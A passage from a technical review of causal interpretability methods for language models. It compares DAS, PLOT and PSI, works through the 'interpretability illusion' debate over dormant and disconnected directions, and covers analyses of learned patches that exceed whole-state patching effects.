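| PLOT alone, with principal components | 76.4% | 95.8% | 86.1% | 68 |
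| Mask over principal components | 77.0% | 94.4% | 85.7% | 15 |

PLOT makes DAS about 20 times faster here and lowers accuracy by two points, which is roughly how much accuracy varies between runs. The mask over principal components is even faster and only slightly less accurate on average, so PLOT's practical advantage is mainly for the position variable. In a small recurrent network that adds four-bit numbers, DAS reached 99.1% with or without PLOT, but PLOT cut the time from 55 seconds to 15. PLOT picked the same time steps as the full search.

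Unlike an ordinary patch, PLOT without DAS multiplies the difference between the runs by a strength that Chang and colleagues tune for accuracy, so it may push a feature past the source's value. Training DAS at the chosen layer avoids this. Because the first stage patches whole states, it can locate a layer where the variable affects the answer, but it doesn't measure how well a subspace there could separate that variable from others. This matters most for RAVEL's cities, which the tests didn't include.

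### Replacing the counterfactual dataset

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (PSI) keeps the same search over sites but changes what researchers have to specify. DAS needs a high-level model that supplies the correct counterfactual answer for each pair, while PSI needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for choosing which one a patch should produce.

Suppose the base prompt asks what color coconuts are and labels its four options X, C, P and A, so the list is those four letters in order. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05 each, it puts 82% of the probability within the list on the second position. The source prompt is another question, chosen at random, for which the model favors the fourth position. The rule copies the model's preferences over positions from the source prompt, so the patched model should favor A, the fourth letter in the base prompt's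 list. For cities, the rule applies only if the prompt asks about the target attribute.

The method does not require the right answers, although the main experiments used them to remove questions the model got wrong. How much work this saves depends on the task. For a carried digit, the list consists of the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so writing the list requires solving the problem.

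With the same rank as DAS at each site, PSI had the higher mean accuracy in 7 of 12 comparisons on multiple choice, science questions and addition. On Llama-3.1, PSI scored 98% to DAS's 94% for the letter in the color questions, and 52% to 54% for the carried digit. But the published DAS results came from fewer training steps and less varied data. With the same number of training steps at one layer of Gemma-2, DAS scored 91.7% for the position of the right option, and versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. PSI's advantage in the main comparison may therefore come largely from differences in training.

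On cities, PSI did worse than DAS for all three attributes in both models. For continent on Llama-3.1, it scored 64%, just above the random subspace's 62%. This is probably because the model spreads its probability over many of the listed answers. For continent, the listed answer it ranked highest was correct on only 43.8% of prompts, so the training targets were poor.

Training on the model's own preferences helps when the model is wrong. On science questions, the researchers trained one subspace on Gemma-2's own probabilities and another on the correct answers. In the 111 test pairs where the model got the source question wrong, patching the first subspace reproduced the model's wrong answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the second. A patch is supposed to carry over what the model computed, which may differ from the correct answer. Training on correct answers can therefore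 give DAS a subspace that represents the model's state less faithfully, even though it scores slightly higher on the benchmark's own test (71.5% against 70.0%).

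## When a patch works through a pathway the model leaves unused

For a patch along a single direction to transfer an attribute, the two runs must differ along that direction, and changes along it must affect the output. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that a direction can meet both conditions by combining two unrelated directions that each meet only one, so neither transfers anything by itself. The patch then produces the counterfactual answer through a pathway that the model doesn't use in ordinary runs. They call this an interpretability illusion. A group that includes the developers of DAS replied that such pathways are real features of the network rather than illusions.

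### Disconnected and dormant directions

A direction is disconnected if changing the activation along it never affects the output. A dormant direction can affect the output, but the activation's value along it is nearly the same in every ordinary run, so copying that value from one run to another barely changes the output.

Take a disconnected direction $v_{\text{disc}}$ along which the two runs differ, and a dormant direction $v_{\text{dorm}}$ at right angles to it. Both have length one. Mixing them equally gives a new direction of length one:

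$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\left(v_{\text{disc}} + v_{\text{dorm}}\right)$$

The runs don't differ along $v_{\text{dorm}}$, so any difference between them along $v$ comes from $v_{\text{disc}}$. But the patch writes this difference back along the whole of $v$, which includes $v_{\text{dorm}}$. The base state therefore moves along the dormant direction by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v_{\text{disc}}^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

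This movement changes the output, while the movement along $v_{\text{disc}}$ has no effect on it. If the mix had weights $\cos\alpha$ and $\sin\alpha$ instead, the factor of ½ would become $\cos\alpha\,\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect the strongest patches of this kind to use the two directions about equally.

### A network with three hidden numbers

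Their toy network multiplies a number $x$ by the weights (1, 0, 1) to get the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the output is 0 × $x$ + 2 × 0 + 1 × $x$ = $x$, the same as the input.

The first hidden number is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The second is dormant, since it is zero for every input but would change the output if it were nonzero. The third carries $x$ to the output.

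Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A patch that transfers the input should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction patched | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), carries $x$ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, the mix | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

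In the last row, the states' components along the mixed direction are 1/√2 and 5/√2. The patch multiplies their difference, 4/√2, by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The second hidden number is now 2, a value it never has in an ordinary run, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces the right answer even though the third number, which normally carries $x$, is still 1.

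The same happens for every pair of inputs. Interchange accuracy is 100% for both (0, 0, 1) and the mix, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

### Two names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a language model using the task about Mary and John. Researchers call this task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object of the last sentence.

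Kevin Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how GPT-2 Small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for the position of the repeated name to the residual stream at the last token. Heads in layers 9 to 11, called name movers, read this signal and copy the other name. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found it contributes little.

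Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction for the position signal in this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording.

An MLP layer in GPT-2 Small expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream to 3,072 hidden activations, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get back to 768. This matrix must therefore send at least 2,304 independent directions to zero. These directions span its null space, and every direction in that space is disconnected because the rest of the model receives only the 768 outputs. The directions at right angles to the null space form the row space.

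Any learned direction splits into a null part and a row part, so researchers can test a patch by applying it along the row part alone. If the effect remains, it didn't depend on the disconnected variation in the null part. If the effect mostly disappears, the row part was close to dormant and the null part supplied the difference between the runs.

No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all the later layers, so the researchers instead counted a direction as disconnected if three name-mover heads don't use it to compute where they attend. The heads use 192 of the 768 dimensions for this. In the results below, FLDD again measures how much of the model's preference for the right name the patch removes.

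| What they patched | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| – row part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| – null part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| – row part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| – null part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

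Removing the null part reduces the MLP direction's effect by about 70%, although the null part has no effect by itself. The two parts have lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts. The null part separates the two orders of the names much more clearly than the row part. Copying all the MLP's hidden activations makes GPT-2 slightly more confident in the original answer, so this layer doesn't seem to send the position signal in ordinary runs.

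The residual-stream direction loses little of its effect when its null part is removed. It also resembles the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the names, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with around 0.03 for two random directions. Of all the heads and MLP layers, only the heads that supply the position signal write to it differently for the two name orders. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS found a faithful direction here. They recommend patching the residual stream because everything earlier layers computed at a token has to pass through it, whereas information can bypass an MLP layer.

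### Why the effect should be common

To test whether the MLP direction reflects something GPT-2 learned, the researchers made a copy of the MLP with random weights that produced outputs of a similar size. They trained DAS on the copy's hidden activations and added the change caused by the patch to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction did. Random weights contain no knowledge of names, so the effect depends on where the layer is in the model. The layer receives the position signal from the residual stream, and its output can reach the name movers.

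By this reasoning, almost any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction. There is always a direction that could affect the output, because $W_{\text{out}}$ can produce any vector in the residual stream. There also has to be a disconnected direction that differs between the runs, which requires the signal to survive the non-linear function. In GPT-2 Small it usually does. A linear classifier used the hidden activations to distinguish adding a random direction to the residual stream from subtracting it. Its accuracy was 87% when the change was 1% of the state's length and 99.6% when it was 10%.

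The problem also occurs with larger subspaces. Patching a rank-100 subspace of the MLP's activations gave an FLDD of 62% and an accuracy of 13%. The researchers then split each of its directions into a null part and a row part and patched all 200 parts together as one subspace, so that differences in the null space could no longer change the activations in the row space. FLDD fell to 17% and accuracy to 2%. In the residual stream, where FLDD was 190% and accuracy 89%, a similar split barely changed either.

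### Facts and rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the effect for facts in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. For example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a patch from "The Colosseum is in" should change this to "Rome". For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a separate direction in the MLP's hidden activations at the last token of the subject (here, the landmark).

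These patches often changed the answer to the intended one. Patching only the row part, or all the MLP's hidden activations, had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null part and about 0.4 with the row part.

The result bears on ROME (rank-one model editing), a method developed by Kevin Meng and colleagues for changing a fact that a model knows. ROME adds a rank-one matrix $ab^\top$ to $W_{\text{out}}$ in one layer. The edit adds the vector $a$ to the layer's output, scaled by the dot product of $b$ and the hidden activation. Peter Hase and colleagues had found, puzzlingly, that ROME also works in layers that don't appear to store the fact.

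A patch along one direction always has a matching edit. If $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the MLP's hidden activations in the two runs, the patch changes the layer's output by

$$\left(v^\top (h_s - h_b)\right) W_{\text{out}}\,v$$

An edit changes it by $(b^\top h_b)\,a$. The two changes are equal if $a$ is the vector above and $b^\top h_b = 1$.

In the toy network, patching along the mix raises the output by 4. An edit with $b$ = (1, 0, 0) does the same by changing the output weights from (0, 2, 1) to (4, 2, 1), so an input of 1 gives 5. But the edit is permanent and affects every input, so the network returns 5$x$ instead of $x$. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers chose $b$ to disturb other activations as little as possible, and the edits changed facts about as often as the patches did.

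They also tested the reverse, starting from ROME edits. In layers 20 to 35, a closely related intervention on a single direction nearly reproduced the edits. Without the null part of that direction, the intervention had almost no effect, and the rewrite score, which is 1 if the model becomes certain of the new answer, was below 0.001.

This could explain the puzzle, because an edit can work through a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues don't count that against ROME, since an edit is supposed to alter the model. But a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in that layer.

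### The case against calling it an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the reasoning and the experiments. They begin with the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful because it carries $x$ to the output. Relative to the output weights (0, 2, 1), this direction splits into a null part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a row part (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the row part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the faithful direction fails the null-space test.

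The same calculation for the mix, (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives an output of 2.6, or 40% of the effect. So the supposedly illusory direction does better on the test than the faithful one.

However, these figures depend on leaving the row part at its reduced length, whereas a subspace patch uses directions of length one. Rescaling the row part to length one removes the loss. The row part is then (0, 2, 1)/√5 for both directions, and patching along it gives the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so both directions pass. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the parts, but they expect this to make the loss even larger.

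The test can't pick out the faithful direction in this network, with or without rescaling, because the row space has only one dimension and copying the state along it always copies the output. In GPT-2 Small, an MLP layer's row space has 768 dimensions, so the row part of a learned direction may carry very little of the difference between the runs, and the rescaled test can give different results for different directions.

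The geometric argument behind the counterexample doesn't depend on the rescaling. Earlier layers determine the directions in which activations vary, and later layers determine the null space. There is no reason for the two to be at right angles, so a direction that represents something the model uses will normally also have a component in the null space. Wu and colleagues agree that MLP layers will often contain directions like the one in GPT-2 Small. They see this as a fact about distributed representations that interpretability methods ought to find.

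They also point out that the labels "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the first two hidden numbers of the toy network by 45 degrees leaves its behaviour unchanged, but the output is now the sum of three contributions:

$$x - x + x = x$$

The mix carries the first $x$, the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the −$x$, and the third hidden number carries the last $x$. Patching the mix from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5 − 1 + 1 = 5. In this description, the network has two positive copies of the input and one negative copy, and the patch changes one of the positive copies. This description is mathematically as correct as the original.

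Makelov and colleagues had conceded this for the toy network. They give another rotation in which the mix is the only direction that carries $x$, and the other two are disconnected and dormant. But they argue that real models are different, because a comparable change of coordinates would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because attention heads and MLP layers have different functions.

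### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues take an accuracy of 4.2%, on a task that GPT-2 gets right 91.6% of the time, to mean that DAS found nothing relevant in the MLP. Their earlier study of Alpaca had accuracies of around 85%. They add that FLDD can look large when the model was barely confident to begin with. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the rest, FLDD is about 50%.

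They repeated the search for the position signal at seven kinds of location in each layer. At layer 8, DAS reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP's hidden activations. Accuracy was about 11% in the residual stream entering the layer, 48% in the output of the attention heads, 0% in the MLP's output, and 69% in the residual stream leaving the layer. Anyone who judged DAS by accuracy would have credited the attention heads, as Wang and colleagues had, but not the MLP.

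The experiment on facts has a different weakness. The researchers trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions can do this. To show that a direction represents something more general, researchers would need to train it on many facts and test it on others.

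### How the objections hold up

The objection about facts is sound. These directions don't show that GPT-2 XL has a general subspace for locations, and the later conference version by Makelov and colleagues suggests that the illusion is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But the experiment still supports a warning against treating a successful patch as evidence of where a fact is stored, because the patches changed answers in layers where copying all the MLP's hidden activations did almost nothing.

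Overfitting is a poor explanation for the result with names, since the researchers tested the MLP direction on new names and sentence templates. In a separate check, they trained DAS on only two names. DAS overfit, but its effect remained small in layers far from the position signal.

Low accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that a component has no relevant structure. When Wu and colleagues trained DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which mattered most in their experiments and which Wang and colleagues had identified as carriers of the signal. Together, those two heads scored below 20%. If a score of 4% meant that a component had no relevant structure, these heads would have none either. Makelov and colleagues prefer FLDD to accuracy because several heads share the signal.

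A large null part doesn't prove much on its own, because faithful directions often have one. The stronger evidence is that DAS also succeeded with random MLP weights and that copying the MLP's whole activation didn't have the intended effect. But Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that comparing a patch with whole-state patching doesn't settle whether its effect is an illusion. They point out that in the toy network, patching the mix and patching the whole state have exactly the same effect. In GPT-2 Small, patching the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful has a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream.

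The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two position signals that normally cancel, as in the rotated toy network. Copying the whole activation would change both and have no net effect, while the learned patch would change only one. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out but consider it unlikely. It seems improbable that strong signals would cancel almost exactly, and by their argument nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would need such a pair. A patch can also succeed when the MLP's weights are random, so the MLP doesn't need to have learned such signals.

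The two sides mostly agree about the arithmetic but differ on what a patch is supposed to explain. For Wu and colleagues, a causal model explains a network if it predicts what the network does under a given set of interventions. By that standard, a well-supported case of an unused pathway would be "evidence of latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues also want the explanation to describe how the network computes its answer when nobody intervenes. The word "illusion" makes sense only to someone who wants to know this, as researchers do when they ask where a model stores a city's continent. The MLP direction shows that GPT-2 would respond to a position signal from layer 8's MLP, but it is poor evidence that this MLP normally sends one.

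### Linking unrelated features

One way to avoid such directions is to train subspaces for something other than the size of their effect. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the state into subspaces that share as little information as possible, and patches them in the residual stream. In the toy network, the mix and the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2 both vary with $x$, so either value can be inferred from the other. A method that penalizes shared information should therefore avoid this split.

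Working in the residual stream doesn't by itself prevent a patch from using a pathway the model leaves unused. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes residual-stream patches that connect an input feature to an output it doesn't control. In the paper's main example, a patch makes the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether the verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, so a competent model shouldn't follow one.

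They call the result a parasite feature and regard the illusion Makelov and colleagues described as a special case. The directions involved don't have to be disconnected or dormant. A model can use the gender direction to choose between "he" and "she", and the direction for the verb's number can be active in ordinary runs. Both directions might therefore pass a null-space test.

Sutter and colleagues use slightly more flexible patches than ordinary DAS. After the rotation, an invertible 2 × 2 matrix mixes two of the coordinates, and the patch swaps the first of the new coordinates. This lets the patch measure the difference between the runs along one direction, amplify it and write it along another. They prove that plain rotations can also produce parasite features, though under stricter conditions. In their experiments, plain rotations had weaker effects.

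With this extra flexibility, the patches in Pythia-1B could control the verb's number using the subject's gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, they could control the carried digit in two-digit addition, where ordinary DAS had failed.

To check whether the second result proves that the model has a variable for the carry, Sutter and colleagues moved states to different points in the learned two-dimensional space and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the perpendicular one, so the result is not proof of such a variable. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

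They also deleted the two learned dimensions for the carry from the residual stream. Llama's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. The model therefore barely needs this subspace to add, even though patching it changes the answer as intended. This isn't conclusive, because later layers can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

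## When a learned part moves the output more than the whole state

In GPT-2 Small, patching the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful shifts the answer further than patching the entire residual stream that contains it. Such results are common. On CausalGym's 29 grammatical tasks, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as whole-state patching.

One explanation is that training isolates the attribute from other information in the state that would interfere with it. Tanyel and Ayvaz argued in November 2026 that most of the extra effect comes instead from the loss, which rewards a patch for moving the output further than the network itself would. To measure this, they compare each learned patch with whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed on the source input. They define the excess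 as how much further the learned patch moves the output than whole-state patching does.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ be the difference between the source and base states, and let $w$ be the gradient of the log odds, which measures how strongly the output responds to each number in the state. A patch that adds a vector $v$ to the base state changes the log odds by about $w^\top v$. This first-order approximation treats the rest of the network as linear.

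Whole-state patching adds $\Delta$. A subspace patch adds only the part of $\Delta$ inside the subspace, $PP^\top\Delta$, and a patch on the orthogonal complement would add the remainder. The two parts sum to $\Delta$, so their effects sum to the effect of the whole:

$$w^\top\Delta = w^\top PP^\top\Delta + w^\top(I - PP^\top)\Delta$$

A learned part therefore exceeds the whole exactly when the remainder has a negative effect. This holds whichever method chose the subspace.

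Suppose the state has two numbers and the log odds are their sum, so the gradient is (1, 1) and the approximation is exact. The source and base runs differ by 1 in the first number and match in the second, so $\Delta$ = (1, 0).

| What is patched | Change to the state | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (1, 0), the direction of the change | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0.707, 0.707), the direction of the gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
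| (0.924, 0.383), halfway between those two | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| (−0.383, 0.924), the remainder | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

No other direction has a larger effect than the halfway one, and its effect exceeds that of patching the whole state because it leaves out the remainder's −0.207. The second number is the same in both runs, but the halfway patch raises it by 0.354. The remainder's only negative contribution is to lower it again by the same amount, so the remainder isn't a separate mechanism that opposes the attribute. The input changes the state along (1, 0), and the effect of that direction is exactly 1. A larger effect therefore doesn't show that a direction isolates the attribute better.

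If the gradient were (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state would have no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the gradient and the change would still have an effect of 0.5. That halfway direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one, as in the debate about illusions.

For a single pair, the best direction is always halfway between the gradient and the change. If the angle between them is $\theta$ (less than 90 degrees), the best effect relative to the whole is

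$$\frac{\text{best single direction}}{\text{whole state}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

This ratio is 1.21 when the angle between the gradient and the change is 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. It equals 1 only when the two point the same way.

A learned direction $d$ has to work for many pairs at once, and its average effect is $d^\top M d$, where $M$ is the symmetrized average of $w\Delta^\top$ over the pairs. The average effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions still add up to the average effect of patching the whole state, but the best single direction can now have a smaller average effect than the whole state. Suppose one pair has $w = \Delta$ = (1, 0) and another has $w = \Delta$ = (0, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair, but any single direction has an average effect of only 0.5.

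### What the loss rewards

The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the loss determines where in this range training ends up. Tanyel and Ayvaz call a loss effect-seeking if it keeps falling as the effect grows, and target-aimed if it is lowest at a particular effect.

Cross-entropy is effect-seeking in practice, but researchers still use it widely. For example, Kumon and Yanaka trained single directions with it in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) to check results they had obtained by activation patching. In the invented pair with "author" and "authors", the source run's log odds are +4. If the two verbs are the only plausible words, a patch that also reaches +4 has a cross-entropy of 0.018, and one that reaches +12 has a cross-entropy of 0.000006. Training therefore favors the second patch, although the network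 never produces such a large change on this pair.

A squared-error loss with the total effect $T$ as its target is the average of $(e_i - T_i)^2$, where $e_i$ is the patch's effect on pair $i$ and $T_i$ is that pair's total effect. This loss penalizes overshooting, so it favors the patch that reaches +4.

However, a direction can produce the target effect and still be wrong. In the two-number example, the direction of the change and the direction of the gradient both have an effect of 1, so their squared errors are equal. But patching along the gradient direction changes a number that the input doesn't affect.

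Probes, differences of means and PCA don't use the effect of the patch, so they don't favor the halfway direction. If every pair changes the state along the same line, the difference of means lies on that line, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole state.

### At the last state before the output

The theory is easiest to test on the output of the last layer at the last token. The model computes the next-word logits from this state alone, so patching the whole state has exactly the same effect, $T$, as replacing the input. Patching the whole state at every token position in one layer also has effect $T$, provided the two inputs have the same length. At most other sites, the effect of whole-state patching differs from $T$. On a sentiment task in Pythia-410m, for example, patching the whole states of only the adjective and the verb moved the output by up to 122% of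 $T$.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, on 90 tasks from six published sources. The sources include CausalGym, RAVEL, the task about Mary and John, and Kumon and Yanaka's grammatical constructions. Nine sentence templates come from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023), a search for a direction that distinguishes positive from negative text. For each task in each model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions with different losses from the same three random starting points, then measured their effects on test pairs. They kept the 1,168 cases with enough test pairs and a total effect clearly above zero.

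With cross-entropy, the effect was significantly above $T$ in 1,103 of the 1,168 cases, and its median across all cases was 2.34 times $T$. With squared error, the median distance from $T$ was 3.0%.

| Tasks | Cases | Cross-entropy: median effect | Squared error: median distance from $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalGym | 404 | 2.79 $T$ | 2.4% |
| CausalGym agreement tasks, changing only the number | 84 | 1.56 $T$ | 1.1% |
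| Constructions from Kumon and Yanaka | 210 | 1.61 $T$ | 4.0% |
| Sentiment templates | 118 | 3.35 $T$ | 8.4% |
| Sentences from real movie reviews | 28 | 3.78 $T$ | 2.5% |
| RAVEL | 270 | 2.35 $T$ | 3.7% |
| Mary and John, two names | 27 | 1.8 $T$ | 0.4–0.5% |
| Mary and John, twenty names | 27 | 0.2 $T$ | 79–83% |

A third loss, from *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions*, trains the patched model to match the source run's output distribution. Training with it also gave results close to $T$, with per-model medians from 0.91 to 1.06 times $T$.

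The angle formula predicts, before any training, the largest effect a direction can have. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average change of the state was 79.7 degrees, which corresponds to a maximum of about 3.3 times $T$. Most of the change in the final state is therefore at right angles to the direction that shifts the output between the two answers, so patching a single direction can move the output much more than patching the whole state. In the thirteen models without a cap on their logits, the prediction was typically within 2–6% of the largest effect that a direct search could find.

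Two groups account for 54 of the 65 cases in which cross-entropy was not significantly above $T$, and the theory helps explain both. The first group is from the task with twenty names, where raising "Mary" over "John" requires a different direction from raising "Jessica" over "Andrew", so no single direction can work well for all pairs. With a subspace of rank 16, DAS exceeded $T$ on this task too. In the second group, the answer that the patch should replace is always "ever", which already has a very low probability (typically 0.3–0.6%). Lowering it further raises the log odds but hardly raises the probability of the right word, so it hardly reduces the cross-entropy loss.

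### Could something else in the state explain the excess?

The rest of the state might contain another attribute that really does push the output the other way. A patch that leaves that attribute out should then have a larger effect than patching the whole state. In CausalGym's agreement tasks, for instance, the source and base sentences can have different nouns ("senators" and "minister") as well as different grammatical number. If the change of noun made the original verb more likely, leaving it out would increase the effect.

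Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by rebuilding the six agreement tasks so that only the number changed. The median effect of cross-entropy directions then ranged from 1.20 to 2.14 times $T$ across models, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 times $T$. The noun therefore doesn't explain the excess in these tasks. The experiment can't separate number from other properties of plural words, and the other tasks had no equivalent test.

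Longer training and new examples didn't remove the excess either. Cross-entropy gave much the same result after ten passes through the training data as after one. In the Mary and John task, it still exceeded $T$ in all 13 cases with two names on sentence templates left out of training.

The excess also persists in larger models. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Llama families, the cross-entropy effect, measured in multiples of $T$, typically grew by 16–29%. The maximum possible effect grew more, by 24–41%.

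### At earlier sites

Earlier in the network, a single site usually carries only part of the total effect, so the effect of whole-state patching has to be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to a billion parameters, at every region of the sentence in every second layer. As in CausalGym, they patched each region's last token.

DAS with cross-entropy moved the output significantly further than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. The median excess at these sites was 0.14 times $T$. This happened at 94–97% of sites on grammatical tasks and at 53–81% on the other tasks.

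Patching a site alone may underestimate what the network does there, because some information might matter only in combination with another token. So the researchers also measured how much each site added when they patched it together with one other region in the same layer. As the reference, they used either this amount or the effect of the site alone, whichever was larger on the training pairs. DAS still exceeded this stronger reference at 15,998 sites. Summed over all sites, 51–64% of DAS's effect, depending on the model, was beyond what whole-state patching produced.

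At 4,300 sites, patching the learned direction had a significant positive effect, but patching the whole state did not, even with the help of another region. Most of these effects were small, with a median of $0.04T$ and nine in ten below $0.43T$. A map of DAS scores would still suggest that the network uses these sites for the task.

The whole state at such a site could contain two signals that cancel, and DAS could be isolating one of them. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the rest of the network receives only the net effect, which they estimate to be at most 0.001 times $T$ at the median site. This shows that the change of input has almost no effect on the answer through these sites, but it doesn't rule out cancelling signals.

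The choice of target also matters more here than at the last state. A squared error aimed at $T$ trains a single site to reproduce the effect of the whole input. The resulting effect typically exceeded that of whole-state patching by $0.09T$, nearly as much as with cross-entropy ($0.11T$). When the target was the site's own whole-state effect, the learned effect stayed close to it. The loss trains for this agreement, so it is not independent evidence that the direction is right.

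Even an untrained direction can move the output more than the whole state does. Outside the Mary and John task, patching the difference of means had 0.88 times the effect of patching the whole state, summed over sites, and patching the average gradient had 0.93 times. Patching the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times the whole-state effect. Whether patching produces an excess therefore depends on the direction, and losses that reward a larger effect favor directions that produce an excess.

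### How a patch can change attention

Patching a token's state changes the information that attention heads copy from that token to later ones, and it can also change how much weight the heads give the token. Each head computes a score for every available token and converts the scores into weights that add up to one.

These scores follow the same geometry as the two-number example. If $a$ is the gradient of a head's score for the patched token, patching the whole state changes the score by about $a^\top\Delta$, and patching only the direction $d$ changes it by about $(a^\top d)(d^\top\Delta)$. When $a$ and $\Delta$ are perpendicular, patching the whole state leaves the score unchanged to first order, but patching a direction halfway between them raises it.

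Raising a token's attention score can sharply increase its attention weight. If a token has 1% of a head's attention, raising its score by 2.3 increases its share to 9%, and raising it by 4.6 increases it to 50%. A learned direction can therefore shift much of a head's attention to a token that would otherwise receive little.

To measure how much of an effect depends on such changes, Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights in all later layers at their values from the base run and repeated the patches. Whole-state patching lost 10% of its summed effect, while DAS lost 39% of its effect and 58% of its excess. At the 4,300 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, DAS lost 75% of its effect.

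Freezing attention removed 57–72% of the median DAS effect on sentences with gaps and on words such as "any" that need a negation, compared with 16–26% on agreement. At the last state before the output, freezing attention made no difference because no attention layers follow it.

### Re-examining the CausalGym ranking

On the task of choosing between "any" and "some" in the 14-million-parameter model, CausalGym reports a log odds ratio of 5.62 for DAS and 0.68 for whole-state patching. The paper includes whole-state patching in its appendix and describes it as much more expressive than the methods it tests, so one would expect it to score at least as high as they do. The model was right only 56% of the time on this task, where guessing would give 50%.

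Tanyel and Ayvaz divided every published score by the whole-state score for the same task and model size. The median ratio for DAS was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine sizes. For the difference of means it was between 0.65 and 0.87, and for the better-scoring version of the probe it was just below 1.

They also found that the released code mistakenly swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences. This has no effect when both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the patched word, as they do in 10 of the 29 tasks. In the other 19, the code uses the wrong token in 12–100% of the training pairs, sometimes a padding token after the end of the sentence.

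After correcting the error, they reran the 19 tasks on the five smallest models for which they had the code running, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The difference of means rose from 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%, and the probes reached 96–100%, as the theory predicts for methods that ignore the patch's effect. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching and came first on every task. The error had made the simpler methods look worse than they are, but it wasn't responsible for DAS's lead.

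Almost all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching is excess, rather than a result of finding better sites. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by rebuilding the benchmark's maps in six models and measuring whole-state patching at the sites where DAS scored highest. Whole-state patching had about the same effect there as at its own best sites.

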